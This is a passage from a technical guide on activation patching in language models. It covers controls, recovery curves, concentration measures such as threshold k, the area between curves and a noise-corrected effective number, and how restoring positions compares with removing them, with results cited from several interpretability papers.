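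Lu and colleagues faced a similar choice about patch size. In Qwen3-30B, their selected expert restored 0.459 more logits than other experts with similar router weights. When they also scaled the patches to equal size, the advantage fell to 0.188. It could have fallen because larger patches have larger effects whatever they contain, or because this expert carries information partly by making a large change. The result is convincing because the advantage is positive with or without scaling, although its size remains uncertain.

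Matching on every property at once soon leaves too few positions. If 30 of the 100 positions are in the question and eight of those are nouns, there are only 56 possible sets of five, so the smallest possible exact p-value is 0.018. If only three of the nouns are at a suitable distance from the end, no matched set of five exists. A better approach is to match on one property at a time and report each result next to the unmatched one. Properties known before patching, such as token type, are also safer to match on than properties the model computes.

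### Why beating random sets doesn't show concentration

As with the permutation tests, enough prompts can make even slight differences between positions significant. If the effects are additive and the ranking is correct, no other set of five positions can have a larger total effect than the top five, so a p-value of 0.001 from 999 draws shows only that the top-ranked positions have larger effects than average.

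The advantage can also be fairly large without any special group of positions. Suppose the 100 true effects follow an exponential distribution, in which small effects are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the mean effect is μ, the share of positions with an effect above t is e^(−t/μ). Let p be the fraction of positions we select, here 0.05. The cut-off for the top p is where

e^(−t/μ) = p, so t = μ ln(1/p)

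An exponential distribution has the same shape above any cut-off as it has above zero, so the selected effects exceed t by μ on average. Their mean is therefore μ + μ ln(1/p), and their share of the total is

p × (1 + ln(1/p)) = 0.05 × (1 + 3.00) = 0.20

This formula treats the number of positions as very large. For exactly n positions, the expected share of the top k is (k/n) × (1 + 1/(k+1) + 1/(k+2) + … + 1/n). With 100 positions and k = 5, this gives 0.05 × 3.904 = 0.195. The five largest effects average 5.2, 4.2, 3.7, 3.4 and 3.1 times the mean, so they decline smoothly, with no gap between important and unimportant positions.

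| Distribution of the 100 effects | Share of the top 5 | Share of 5 random positions |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5% | 5% |
| In the proportions 100, 99, 98 … 1 | 10% | 5% |
| Exponential | 20% | 5% |
| Invented example, on held-out prompts | 50% | 5% |

If the effects of 100 positions follow an exponential distribution, a researcher could correctly report that the top five positions recover four times as much as five random ones, with no noise in the ranking and the smallest p-value the number of draws allows. The other 95 positions would still carry 80 percent of the effect.

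The 50 percent in the invented example is well above this, and exponential effects would need about 19 positions to reach it. But a distribution with a heavier tail can reach 50 percent with five. For example, if the logarithms of the effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.645, the top 5 percent of positions carry half of the total. The effect would be fairly concentrated even though there is no separate class of important positions. Random sets alone can't show how concentrated an effect is, so the researcher also needs to measure the share that the top k positions carry.

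Similarly, Shi and colleagues' results show that a circuit can beat chance without having the right parts. They tested two circuits built into models by hand and four previously found in trained models. The hand-built circuits behaved as expected. The other four didn't meet all of the strict criteria, but Shi and colleagues still describe them as far from random. In two of these four, removing 20 percent of the connections barely changed how well the circuit imitated the model.

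### Separating content from place

Patching the top five positions replaces what they contain and interrupts the model's normal processing there. Patching random positions instead shows whether it matters where the patch goes. To test whether the clean information matters, the researcher keeps the positions fixed and changes the donor, the run that supplies the patched activations.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a clear case where replacing the model's state at one position had a large effect, but the content of the replacement made almost no difference. On the John and Mary task, the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia wrongly prefers the repeated name early in training, with an average logit difference of −0.753. Patching in a state from a sentence with another name at the position of the second mention raised the difference by 0.953, enough to reverse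 the preference. Patching in a random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920. After training, the same two patches lowered the difference by 4.123 and 4.126.

The effect of the random vectors depended on their position. At the same early stage of training, they raised the difference by 2.152 at the first mention of the repeated name, but lowered it by 3.536 at the other name and by 0.815 at the token after the first mention. A researcher who compared the second mention only with other positions could therefore have concluded that the new name's information caused the change there.

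In a denoising experiment, a suitable mismatched donor is a clean prompt about something unrelated to either answer. For the Eiffel Tower example, the researcher could patch states from a sentence of the same form about a landmark in Tokyo into the Colosseum run. If this raised the score for "Paris" relative to "Rome" as much as Eiffel Tower states do, the patch would be working by removing information about the Colosseum. Lu and colleagues ran such a test on their Qwen3 expert. A patch from the right fact restored 0.463 logits, while patches from other facts changed the result by −0.032, so the effect depended on the content of the patched states.

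Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, combines a changed donor with a random control. The task is to complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Wessel took the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples and patched them into prompts with only one. For Gemma 2 2B on ABA patterns, accuracy changed as follows:

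| Patch | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| All selected heads | 87.5% |
| The same number of other heads, chosen at random | 9.0% |
| Induction heads only, same tokens in the donor | 70.5% |
| Induction heads only, different tokens in the donor | 54.0% |

The induction heads are the ones that seem to continue the pattern abstractly. They kept about 69 percent of their improvement over the unpatched model when the donor's tokens were entirely different, so they mostly carried the rule rather than the particular tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, both donors gave 83.0 percent. So a mismatched donor is most informative when it changes one thing at a time.

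The random heads are a weaker control. Wessel drew them from outside the selected heads and notes that about 90 percent of heads have almost no causal effect, so most of the random ones probably had little chance of helping. They are still worth patching because they sometimes help. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching them raised accuracy on ABA patterns from 59.5 to 66.5 percent, a fifth of the improvement from patching all the selected heads.

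Prompts with no examples, which are compatible with both rules, give a more convincing result. Patching 16 heads from an ABA donor made Gemma follow the ABA rule in 56.0 percent of cases, and patching the same heads from an ABB donor made it follow the ABB rule in 72.5 percent. The prompts were also the same, so the donor's content must have determined the answer.

The researcher can also move the clean states from the top five positions, either by shuffling them among those positions or by writing them into five random ones. If recovery persists after the shuffle, it depends on the information but not on its exact arrangement. If recovery disappears, the reason is less clear, because states also contain information about their own place in the text and may not work elsewhere.

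Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Positions Are Not Facts* that identical text can have very different effects in different places. They hid parts of a prompt by blocking the model's attention to them, a more drastic change than patching. One prompt asked for the label on an inspection record and contained the same irrelevant 31-token passage twice. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly in 8 of 240 cases with the earlier copy hidden and in 146 with the later copy hidden, the same number as with nothing hidden. Five other models answered all 240 questions correctly whichever copy was hidden.

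The problem appeared with only one model and one phrasing of the question. When the question named the inspection record explicitly, Llama 3.2 3B answered every question correctly too, even with an early part of the irrelevant text hidden. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the model has read different text before each of the two copies, so the gap isn't necessarily due to position alone.

The apparent result here depends greatly on the choice of control. Hiding the outdated record that the study was about gave 199 correct answers. This is 80 percentage points better than hiding irrelevant text early in the prompt, but only 21 points better than hiding irrelevant text late in the prompt. A single control passage, even one matched for length and wording, can therefore be badly misleading. Drawing many control passages from different positions would show how unusual the early one is.

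### Running the test on a model with random weights

A method might find concentrated effects in any network with the same architecture, even one that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the photographs. This happened because they had not corrected for the many places they tested.

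Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with BERT after replacing its weights with random ones. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal states over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a classifier trained on the states did better than chance. Even random weights preserve some information about which words a sentence contains, so the classifier's success is not entirely spurious, but it can't be evidence that the model has learned to represent sentiment. The researchers propose comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised model, and call this "a very low bar".

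For patching by position, a random-weight model shows how much concentration comes from the prompts and the architecture. For example, patching the changed tokens in an early layer will recover most of the effect even in an untrained model. If the trained model shows the same concentration at the same layer, we learn little from the result about what the model has learned.

An untrained model's logits do not systematically favor the right answer, so the clean–corrupted gap is small and may have either sign. This makes recovery fractions unstable and can cause effects to cancel when averaged over prompts. One solution is to average the absolute change in logit difference at each position and compare how steeply these averages fall off in the trained and untrained models. The researcher should repeat the full procedure, including the ranking, with several sets of random weights, because the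 trained model's top five positions have no special status in an untrained one.

### Comparing the top k with simple rules

It is also worth comparing the ranked positions with sets that require no causal ranking, such as:

- the last k eligible tokens
- the k tokens that receive the most attention
- the tokens that differ between the two prompts
- k punctuation marks or line breaks

The researcher patches each set on the same held-out prompts and, for each prompt, compares its effect with that of the top k positions. The last five tokens form a single set, so the uncertainty in that comparison comes only from the prompts.

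If the last five tokens in the invented example recovered 0.43, almost as much as the top five, the effect would be just as concentrated. But the researcher would have learned little from the ranking that they couldn't have guessed, and could describe the effect's location more simply as "the end of the prompt". If the last five recovered only 0.10, recency couldn't explain the result.

Some plausible rules for choosing tokens do worse than choosing at random. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* found that patching only line breaks or sentence endings did far worse on the maths problems than patching random tokens. Researchers often read a model's state at the end of a sentence because they expect it to summarise what came before. Part of the gap may arise because there are so few of these tokens, so a fair test would compare them with equally small random sets.

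A sophisticated rule can also fail to beat random selection. Zhou and colleagues built detectors to decide which outdated records to hide from a model. Two of the detectors classified all 300 synthetic test cases correctly. But in 14 comparisons on natural text, hiding the records that detectors chose never showed a clear advantage over hiding the same proportion at random. Without the random control, the detectors' accuracy could easily have been mistaken for evidence that they were choosing the right records to hide.

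## Measuring how concentrated the effect is

In the invented example, the top five positions recover 0.45 on held-out prompts, half as much as the full patch. We can't tell from this whether a sixth position would add another 0.09 or almost nothing.

A low score at a single k is ambiguous too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores circuits at 5 percent of the model's full size. With one fast ranking method, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3 even on the kind of prompts used to find them, and four scored zero or less. The circuits may have been too small, or the ranking may have put the wrong parts first. The researcher has to vary the circuit size to tell which.

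### The shape of the recovery curve

With a single ranking, the researcher can patch the top k positions for every k from 1 to 100. On 100 held-out prompts this takes 10,000 forward passes, about as many as ranking the positions on the other 100 prompts. The plot shows recovery against k, the average recovery for random sets of k positions, and a horizontal line at 0.90 for the full patch.

Suppose the top five positions have an effect of 0.09 each, the other 95 equally share a total effect of 0.45, and all effects add up. The curve climbs to 0.45 at k = 5 and then flattens sharply, reaching 0.52 at k = 20, 0.66 at k = 50 and 0.90 at k = 100. The random curve is a straight line from 0 to 0.90.

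If the top-k curve reaches the ceiling at k = 5 and stays there, five positions are enough, and the random curve shows whether randomly chosen positions would work as well. In the earlier example with ten copies of the same fact, any one of ten positions is enough, so the top-k curve reaches its plateau at k = 1, and random sets recover 0.37 at k = 5 and 0.81 at k = 20.

A straight line means higher-ranked positions do no better than lower-ranked ones on new prompts. The positions may matter equally, or the ranking may be mostly noise. Ranking on more prompts helps distinguish these cases, because the held-out curve will start to bend upwards if the positions really differ. The door code from the earlier example also produces a straight line, since any fixed set of k positions contains the code in about k percent of prompts.

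A late jump in recovery often means that the effect depends on several positions together. If it depends on both positions 12 and 37, recovery stays at zero until the patched set includes both. But a jump also appears if the ranking wrongly placed a position with a strong effect near the bottom. Patching only the position added at the jump distinguishes these cases, because it recovers the effect by itself only if it was misranked.

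If the curve falls after a peak, the positions added after the peak oppose the effect. In the earlier example of signed ranking, the running total rises from 1.2 to 2.1 and 2.4, then falls to 1.6 when the opposing position is added. Li and colleagues also found that adding attention heads sometimes lowered their score, but their score can also fall because it penalises overshoot, counting a recovery of 1.2 as 0.8. A researcher who uses such a score should also plot the raw recovery.

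### The smallest k that reaches a threshold

A simple summary is the smallest number of positions, k, that recovers a given share of the full patch's effect. In the invented example, k is 5 for 50 percent and 81 for 90 percent, because five positions account for half of the effect and the other half is spread evenly over the rest. The effect is therefore fairly concentrated when measured at 50 percent, but spread over most of the prompt when measured at 90 percent.

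Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, found a similar conflict in two versions of GPT-2 small. One had ordinary further training, and the other had training to withstand small hostile changes to its input. Both solved the John and Mary task with over 99 percent accuracy. Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections in each model and recorded the first tested circuit size that reached each level of recovery:

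| Recovery | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model needs about half as many connections at 70 percent but eight times as many at 95 percent. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the ties at 1,000 may not be exact. The true crossing could be anywhere between 1,000 and the next smaller size tested.

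If the curve doesn't reach the threshold within the sizes tested, the researcher should say so. In Li and colleagues' search, one attention head was enough to pass the thresholds for one ordering of their symbols, and three for another. For a third ordering, the search reached its limit of 12 heads and removed only 0.66 of the effect, short of the required 0.85, so the researcher should report that this ordering needs more than 12 heads.

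Threshold k doesn't require additive effects as long as the researcher patches the positions together. If the researcher adds up separate contributions instead, the count depends heavily on how their signs are handled. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split the logit of a predicted token into contributions from 46,080 components of a model built like GPT-2 small, then counted how many of the largest contributions made up 90 percent of the total. The median count over 115 predictions was 53 for the net total, 11,974 for the total of the positive contributions, and 23,971 for the total of the absolute values.

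The negative contributions were about 20 times as large as the net total, so the positive ones must have been about 21 times as large. The running total passes 90 percent of the net after 53 components, climbs to about 21 times the net, and falls back as the negative contributions are added. Oskin prefers the net count, arguing that the opposing contributions mostly help maintain the model's internal state generally rather than support a rival answer. But these sums don't predict the effect of an intervention well. When Oskin removed the top components, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of their summed contributions.

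The effect of a joint intervention can also cross a threshold more than once as the set of positions grows. Oskin found that, for 11 to 28 percent of predictions, removing a larger set restored the original prediction after removing a smaller set had changed it. A binary search over k can then miss the first crossing, so it is safer to test the sizes in increasing order and note any later fall below the threshold.

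### The area between the curves

The area between the top-k curve and the random curve takes every k into account. To calculate it, divide k by the number of eligible positions and recovery by that of the full patch, so that both axes run from 0 to 1. In the invented example, the top-k curve then runs straight from (0, 0) to (0.05, 0.5) and from there to (1, 1). The area under it is

0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.725

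The random curve is the diagonal, which has an area of 0.5 under it, so the area between the two curves is 0.225. This area is 0 if all positions matter equally and just under 0.5 if one position accounts for the whole effect. If the effects are additive and none are negative, doubling the area gives the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality.

The summaries can rank the same effects differently, as these additive examples with 100 positions show. The last column gives the effective number of positions, explained below.

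| Distribution of effects | k for 50% | k for 90% | Area, linear k | Area, log k | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 50 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| In the proportions 100, 99, 98 … 1 | 30 | 69 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 75 |
| Exponential | 19 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 50 |
| Invented example | 5 | 81 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 19 |

On a linear scale, the exponential distribution has a slightly larger area than the invented example, even though the exponential's top five positions carry only 20 percent of the effect. The range from k = 1 to k = 10 takes up less than a tenth of the axis, so a sharp early rise adds little area. On a logarithmic scale, that range counts as much as the range from 10 to 100, and the invented example comes out as more concentrated. The log column gives the average height difference between the two curves from k = 1 to k = 100.

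Like threshold k, the area doesn't assume additivity, but interactions between positions affect how to interpret it. If any one of ten positions is enough to recover the full effect, the area on a linear scale is only about 0.08, because the random curve rises almost as fast as the top-k curve. If opposing positions push the top-k curve above the ceiling, the overshoot adds to the area, so the researcher should also report the curve's peak.

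### How MIB summarises circuits of different sizes

*MIB* (2025) introduces a benchmark that applies the same idea to the components of a model. It compares methods for finding circuits by keeping the top-ranked connections, replacing the rest with their values from a corrupted prompt, and measuring the share of the clean–corrupted gap that remains. This share is the circuit's faithfulness, f. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) lists ten sizes for its experiments on the benchmark, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections. If s is the fraction of connections kept, the benchmark's two summaries are

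CPR = ∫ f(s) ds and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(s)| ds

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. CPR rewards a circuit for outperforming the full model, while CMD penalises it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding the components that help a model do a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

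MIB scores random circuits separately instead of subtracting a random curve. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2, random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, while circuits ranked by exact patching had 0.01. If we join the tested points with straight lines, a curve that stays at zero until half of the connections are included and reaches 1 only when all of them are would score 0.75. If the connections' effects were additive, random circuits would score 0.5. So a random half of the connections probably does almost none of the task, which suggests that many connections work only in combination.

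Both integrals use a linear scale, so half of their weight falls on circuits that contain at least half of the connections. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) object in *Slaying the Hydra* that circuits this large recover the behaviour under nearly every ranking. In their example from Qwen3-1.7B, a curve that rises late and overshoots scores better on both CPR and CMD than one that rises early. The early curve scores better on their alternative, the circuit recognition score, which uses a logarithmic scale. A logarithmic scale is also the better choice for token positions if the claim is about a handful of them.

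### The effective number of positions

The effective number of positions summarises single-position effects without a ranking or a threshold. If eᵢ is the effect of restoring position i alone, it is

N = (Σ eᵢ)² / Σ eᵢ²

If D positions have equal effects and the rest have none, N equals D. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) studies the same formula, called the participation ratio, as a measure of how many dimensions brain activity occupies. They describe it as a soft count. Adding a position with a tiny effect would raise an ordinary count by one but barely change N.

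In the invented example, five positions have an effect of 0.09 and 95 have an effect of 0.45 / 95 = 0.0047:

N = 0.90² / (5 × 0.09² + 95 × 0.0047²) = 0.81 / 0.0426 ≈ 19

An N of 19 means that the effect is as concentrated, by this measure, as one shared evenly among 19 positions. The top 19 positions recover 0.52, or 57 percent of the full patch, so they don't carry the whole effect.

The formula assumes that the effects add up, which the researcher can check by comparing their sum with the effect of the full patch. If either position 12 or position 37 is enough on its own, each scores 1 and N is 2, though only one is needed. If the model needs both, each scores 0 and N is undefined. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from the John and Mary task, where some attention heads take over only when others stop working. Removing the main group alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with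 0.74 for the backups. When they prevented later components from compensating, the effect was 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups. Such errors in the single effects would also make N wrong.

Negative effects also distort N because they cancel positive ones in the sum. If ten positions have effects of +0.1 and five have −0.1, the sum is 0.5 and N is 1.7, although 15 positions influence the answer. Absolute values would give 15, but they also count noise as effects. With 100 positions that do nothing and normally distributed errors, absolute values give an N of about 64. It is better to keep the signs and report the total of the negative effects separately.

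### Correcting the effective number for noise

Signed effects are also biased by noise, in the direction of concentration. Take the evenly spread example, with 100 true effects of 0.009 and an independent error of 0.02 in each estimate. Squaring an estimate adds 0.02² = 0.0004 to its expected square, nearly five times the true 0.000081. The errors also add 0.04 to the squared sum. The result is roughly

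N ≈ (0.81 + 0.04) / (100 × 0.000481) = 0.85 / 0.0481 ≈ 18

The true value is 100. Noise therefore makes a perfectly even effect look about as concentrated as the invented example looks without noise. With the same noise, the invented example would give about 10.

To remove this bias, the researcher splits the 200 prompt pairs into two halves and estimates every effect in each. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two estimates for position i, the corrected formula is

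N = (Σ aᵢ)(Σ bᵢ) / Σ aᵢbᵢ

Errors in the two halves are independent, so the products of those errors average to zero. For the even effect, the expected numerator is 0.81 and the expected denominator is 0.0081, so their ratio is 100. Chun and colleagues correct for noise in the same way, by multiplying measurements from two trials with the same stimuli. They note that the ratio of two unbiased estimates still has a small bias.

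The corrected figure can be very uncertain when the effect is widely spread. Under the same assumptions, the figure for the even effect would fall between 67 and 200 in about two-thirds of experiments, and the denominator would be negative in about 4 percent. For the invented example, the figure would fall between 14 and 26 in about two-thirds of experiments. Averaging the products over all pairs of different prompts, instead of using a single split, narrows the range for the even effect to about 74 to 154.

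The correction matters less when the errors are small. Oskin used a split-half version of it to measure how varied a model's internal representations of tokens were. The correction changed each result by less than one, for values mostly between 30 and 107.

### Prompt length, tokenisation and averages

Finding half of the effect in five of 100 positions is a different result from finding it in five of 1,000. Suppose a researcher adds 900 positions with no effect to the invented example. The top five still carry half of the effect and the true N is still 19, but the linear area rises from 0.225 to 0.47. N computed without noise correction would fall to about 3, because each added position adds its squared error to the denominator. The researcher should therefore report k, n and k/n, and leave out positions that can't affect the answer.

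k and k/n can disagree about which of two models is more concentrated, as they do for Elimadi's. Accounting for 90 percent of the total attribution on the John and Mary task took 276 internal features in the robust model and 343 in the ordinary one, but these were 23.1 percent of the robust model's active features and 21.3 percent of the ordinary model's. Elimadi uses the absolute number because it determines how much a person would have to inspect. The fraction matters more for discarding entries from the key-value cache.

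Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, varied the number of candidates directly. They split the internal states of Gemma-2-2B into as few as 16,384 and as many as 1,048,576 features and estimated each feature's influence on the output. The number of features above a fixed threshold rose from 328 to 1,427, while the effective number stayed at about 280. Their scores are averages of absolute values, so opposing effects can't cancel, but noise could still inflate the weaker scores.

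Tokenisation also changes the count. If a name carries the whole effect, N is 4 when the tokeniser splits the name into four equally important tokens and 1 when it keeps the name whole. For a claim about words, the researcher can treat each word as one unit by patching all of its tokens together, then compare its effect with that of random words of similar length.

Adding up the tokens' separate scores is less reliable. Haklay and colleagues found that positive and negative scores at different positions cancel, and that many small effects can outrank one large one. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, summing over positions before taking absolute values changed 17.1 percent of the connections ranked in the top 1 percent, compared with 3.9 percent when using different subsets of the data.

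Averaging over prompts spreads out an effect like that of the door code, so N can be 1 within every prompt but 100 for the average effects. The researcher should therefore also calculate N for each prompt and report the median. Correcting these values for noise requires two estimates per prompt, for example from two different donors.

Grouping positions by role brings N back to 1 if the role is known. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023) groups tokens this way to compare sentences of different lengths, with categories such as the last token of the subject and the middle tokens of the text after it. But a category of middle tokens may contain one token or twenty, so its average effect per token doesn't show its total effect.

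### Reporting the results

A results table for the invented example might look like this. All the figures, including the 95 percent intervals over prompts, are made up.

| Measure | Top-ranked positions | Random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery, k = 1 | 0.09 (0.05–0.13) | 0.01 |
| Recovery, k = 5 | 0.45 (0.36–0.54) | 0.04 |
| Recovery, k = 20 | 0.52 (0.43–0.61) | 0.18 |
| Recovery, k = 50 | 0.66 (0.58–0.74) | 0.45 |
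| Recovery, all 100 | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) | 0.90 |
| Smallest k for 50% of the full patch | 5 (5–21) | 50 |
| Smallest k for 90% of the full patch | 81 (77–85) | 90 |
| Area between the curves, linear k | 0.225 (0.175–0.275) | 0 |
| Effective number, corrected for noise | 19 (11–34) | – |

The interval for the 50 percent threshold extends to 21 positions because the curve is almost flat after k = 5. If the top five positions recovered only 0.36, it would take 16 more to recover the remaining 0.09, and a threshold count reported without an interval would not show this uncertainty.

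The researcher obtains the intervals by resampling the held-out prompts, or whole families of them, and recalculating each row. For the effective number, the researcher has to resample each half separately. Otherwise copies of the same prompt could end up in both halves, and the two halves' errors would no longer be independent. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also recommends including an empty circuit as a control and reporting the number of prompts. It plots separate curves for the prompts that the full model gets right and wrong, because a good average score can hide disagreement on individual answers.

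Intervals over prompts also require distinct prompts. Li and colleagues compared two ways of choosing eight heads, but gave an interval for the difference (0.015 to 0.065) only when the symbols were randomly ordered.

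## What a recovery fraction does and does not establish

Suppose the 0.60 in the invented example had held up on new prompts instead of falling to 0.45, ruling out selection bias. The researcher could then report that, at this layer and on prompts of this kind, restoring five positions recovers 60 percent of the gap between the corrupted and clean answers. This result alone does not establish that the five positions hold 60 percent of the information and the rest hold 40 percent, that the model needs these five in particular, that the information originates in them, or that editing them would control the answer. Each of these claims needs a further premise, which may be false.

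### Effect and information

A recovery fraction of 0.60 means that the five positions hold 60% of the information only if the logit difference rises in proportion to the information the model receives. Suppose the two prompts differ only in whether they name the Eiffel Tower or the Colosseum. The states at the five positions might be enough to identify the landmark with certainty, and so hold all of the information. Restoring them could still recover only 0.60 of the logit difference, because later layers also use corrupted states at other positions.

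Information can also be present without having any effect. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) examined Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name, such as "billing", and a description, and the model scores the option at a marker token in front of it. From the first layer onwards, a simple classifier could identify the option's name from the marker's state with at least 90 percent accuracy, but restoring the markers' states before layer 13 recovered almost nothing.

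Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, found a similar mismatch in two models that answer questions about pictures. They trained a decoder to reconstruct each region of a picture from the key-value cache, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell when they hid that region's cache entries. How well the decoder reconstructed a region did not predict how much the answer depended on it, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.05. Writing that five positions "carry 60 percent of the effect" is therefore safer than writing that they "hold 60 percent of the information".

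### What the other 95 positions can do

The claim that the other positions hold the remaining 40 percent assumes that effects add up. Even then the figure would be wrong, because the full patch recovers only 0.90, which leaves 0.30 for the other 95. The complement test measures their effect directly: the researcher patches all 95 and leaves the top five corrupted. Suppose this recovers 0.85:

| Positions patched | R | Gain when the other group is already clean |
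|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |
| Other 95 | 0.85 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| All 100 | 0.90 | – |

Five positions recover 0.60 of the effect, two-thirds of the 0.90 that all 100 recover, so in that sense the effect is concentrated. It is also redundant, because the other 95 positions recover 0.85 without them. The overlap, 0.60 + 0.85 − 0.90 = 0.55, is the part of the effect that either group can recover on its own.

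The top five positions have no single correct share, because they add 0.60 if patched first and 0.05 if patched last. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley values, 0.325 for the top five and 0.575 for the rest. These add up to 0.90, but neither is the result of an actual patch.

If the other 95 had recovered 0.30, the effects of the two groups would have been additive. If they had recovered 0.10, the full patch would have exceeded the sum of the parts by 0.20, so some of the effect would have required both groups. An overlap doesn't prove that both groups contain the same fact. Two different clues could each push an attention head close to its maximum response, and the second clue would then add little.

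For residual stream patches at a single layer, the complement test is almost the same experiment as removing the top five from the clean run. In both cases the five are corrupted and the other 95 are clean, and later layers compute the answer from those states regardless of which run the researcher started with. The only difference is the last position, which is corrupted in the complement test and clean in the removal test. A complement score of 0.85 therefore suggests that removing the top five would destroy at most about 0.15 of the gap. The equivalence doesn't hold for patches to keys, values or the output of a single component, which leave the residual stream in place.

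### Four outcomes of restoring and removing

Because restoring and removing can disagree, running both tests gives four possible outcomes, each of which supports a different statement:

| | Removing the positions destroys most of the effect | Removing them destroys little |
|---|---|---|
| **Restoring them recovers most of the effect** | "These positions are enough to restore the effect, and the model relies on them." | "These positions are enough to restore the effect, but the model can do without them." |
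| **Restoring them recovers little** | "The model relies on these positions, but they are not enough by themselves." | "These positions have little effect on their own." |

Each statement also needs to include the layer and the kind of prompt. With a complement score of 0.85, the invented example belongs in the top right cell. Positions in the bottom right cell aren't necessarily irrelevant. In the earlier example with two necessary facts and two copies of each, every position scores zero on both tests. A set in the top left cell isn't necessarily as small as possible, because one of the five positions might add nothing.

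Khan and colleagues provide a clear case of two routes that can replace each other. They tested a version of Laya that they had trained further, using 951 questions. They either deleted the descriptions, blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in every layer, or did both. The model's accuracy was:

| | Descriptions present | Descriptions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Markers can attend to names** | 86.4% | 83.8% |
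| **Markers can't attend to names** | 86.3% | 12.7% |

A researcher who removed one route at a time would conclude that neither matters much. Removing both lowers accuracy below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, so it probably also distorts the model's choices in some other way.

In this case, both routes are always available, whereas the backup heads in the John and Mary task become active only when other heads fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work on this "Hydra effect" in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss. If an attention head normally adds 3.0 points of logit difference and its backup replaces 2.1 of them, removing the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.9, so the removal test understates the head's usual contribution by 70 percent.

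### Other sets of five

Finding one set of five positions that works doesn't rule out others, and random controls are unlikely to include them. If 1,000 of the 75 million possible sets of five worked as well as the top five, 999 random draws would have about a 1.3 percent chance of including at least one of them.

A better test is to leave the top five positions corrupted, rank the remaining 95 again, and patch the best five of those on held-out prompts. If the new set recovers 0.55, the original five are not unique. If it recovers 0.05, there may be no other small set with a large effect, even though the other 95 together recover 0.85. The effect would then have one concentrated route and one spread over many positions. But a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the ranking can miss positions that work only in combination.

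### Removing one piece at a time

Redundancy can also make each piece look unimportant on its own, as Zhou and colleagues warn. They divided pictures into 16 regions each and hid one region at a time. They describe the effects of single regions as small, but hiding the whole picture lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.1 in Gemma-4-12B and 9.9 in InternVL3.5-8B. They attribute this difference to the models' reliance on many regions at once.

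A small average effect per region is weak evidence for this explanation. If effects add up, the average must be 8.1 / 16, or about 0.5, however they are distributed. The results of hiding random groups of regions are more informative. The last two columns are calculations for two simple cases:

| Regions hidden | Gemma | InternVL | Expected if effects add up | Expected if either of two regions is enough |
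|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 (18%) | 1.79 (18%) | 25% | 5% |
| 8 | 3.04 (38%) | 3.53 (36%) | 50% | 23% |
| 12 | 5.17 (64%) | 6.35 (64%) | 75% | 55% |
| 16 | 8.1 (100%) | 9.9 (100%) | 100% | 100% |

The measured effects fall between the two cases in both models. If the figures for the whole image come from comparable images, this suggests moderate redundancy.

A few regions also mattered far more than the rest, even though the models could partly make up for the loss of some regions. The questions were about text in the pictures, and Zhou and colleagues could locate the answer in 59 of them. Hiding a region that contained the answer had a larger effect than hiding another region, by 3.23 in Gemma and 4.16 in InternVL. These differences were around 40 percent of the effect of hiding the whole picture. Hiding the 12 regions that received the least attention had an effect of only 2.84 in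 Gemma and 2.49 in InternVL, about half the effect of hiding 12 at random, or less.

### Sources and relays

Positions can carry an effect without being where the information comes from. In a pair of prompts, the difference always starts at the changed tokens, so any other position that carries the effect must have received the information from them. Khan and colleagues followed this transfer through Laya's 28 layers. Their clean prompts gave each option its original name, and their corrupted prompts moved each name to another option's description. They measured how far the option with the correct description led its best rival, and used 160 questions to calculate these recovery fractions:

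| Positions patched | Layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Option names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
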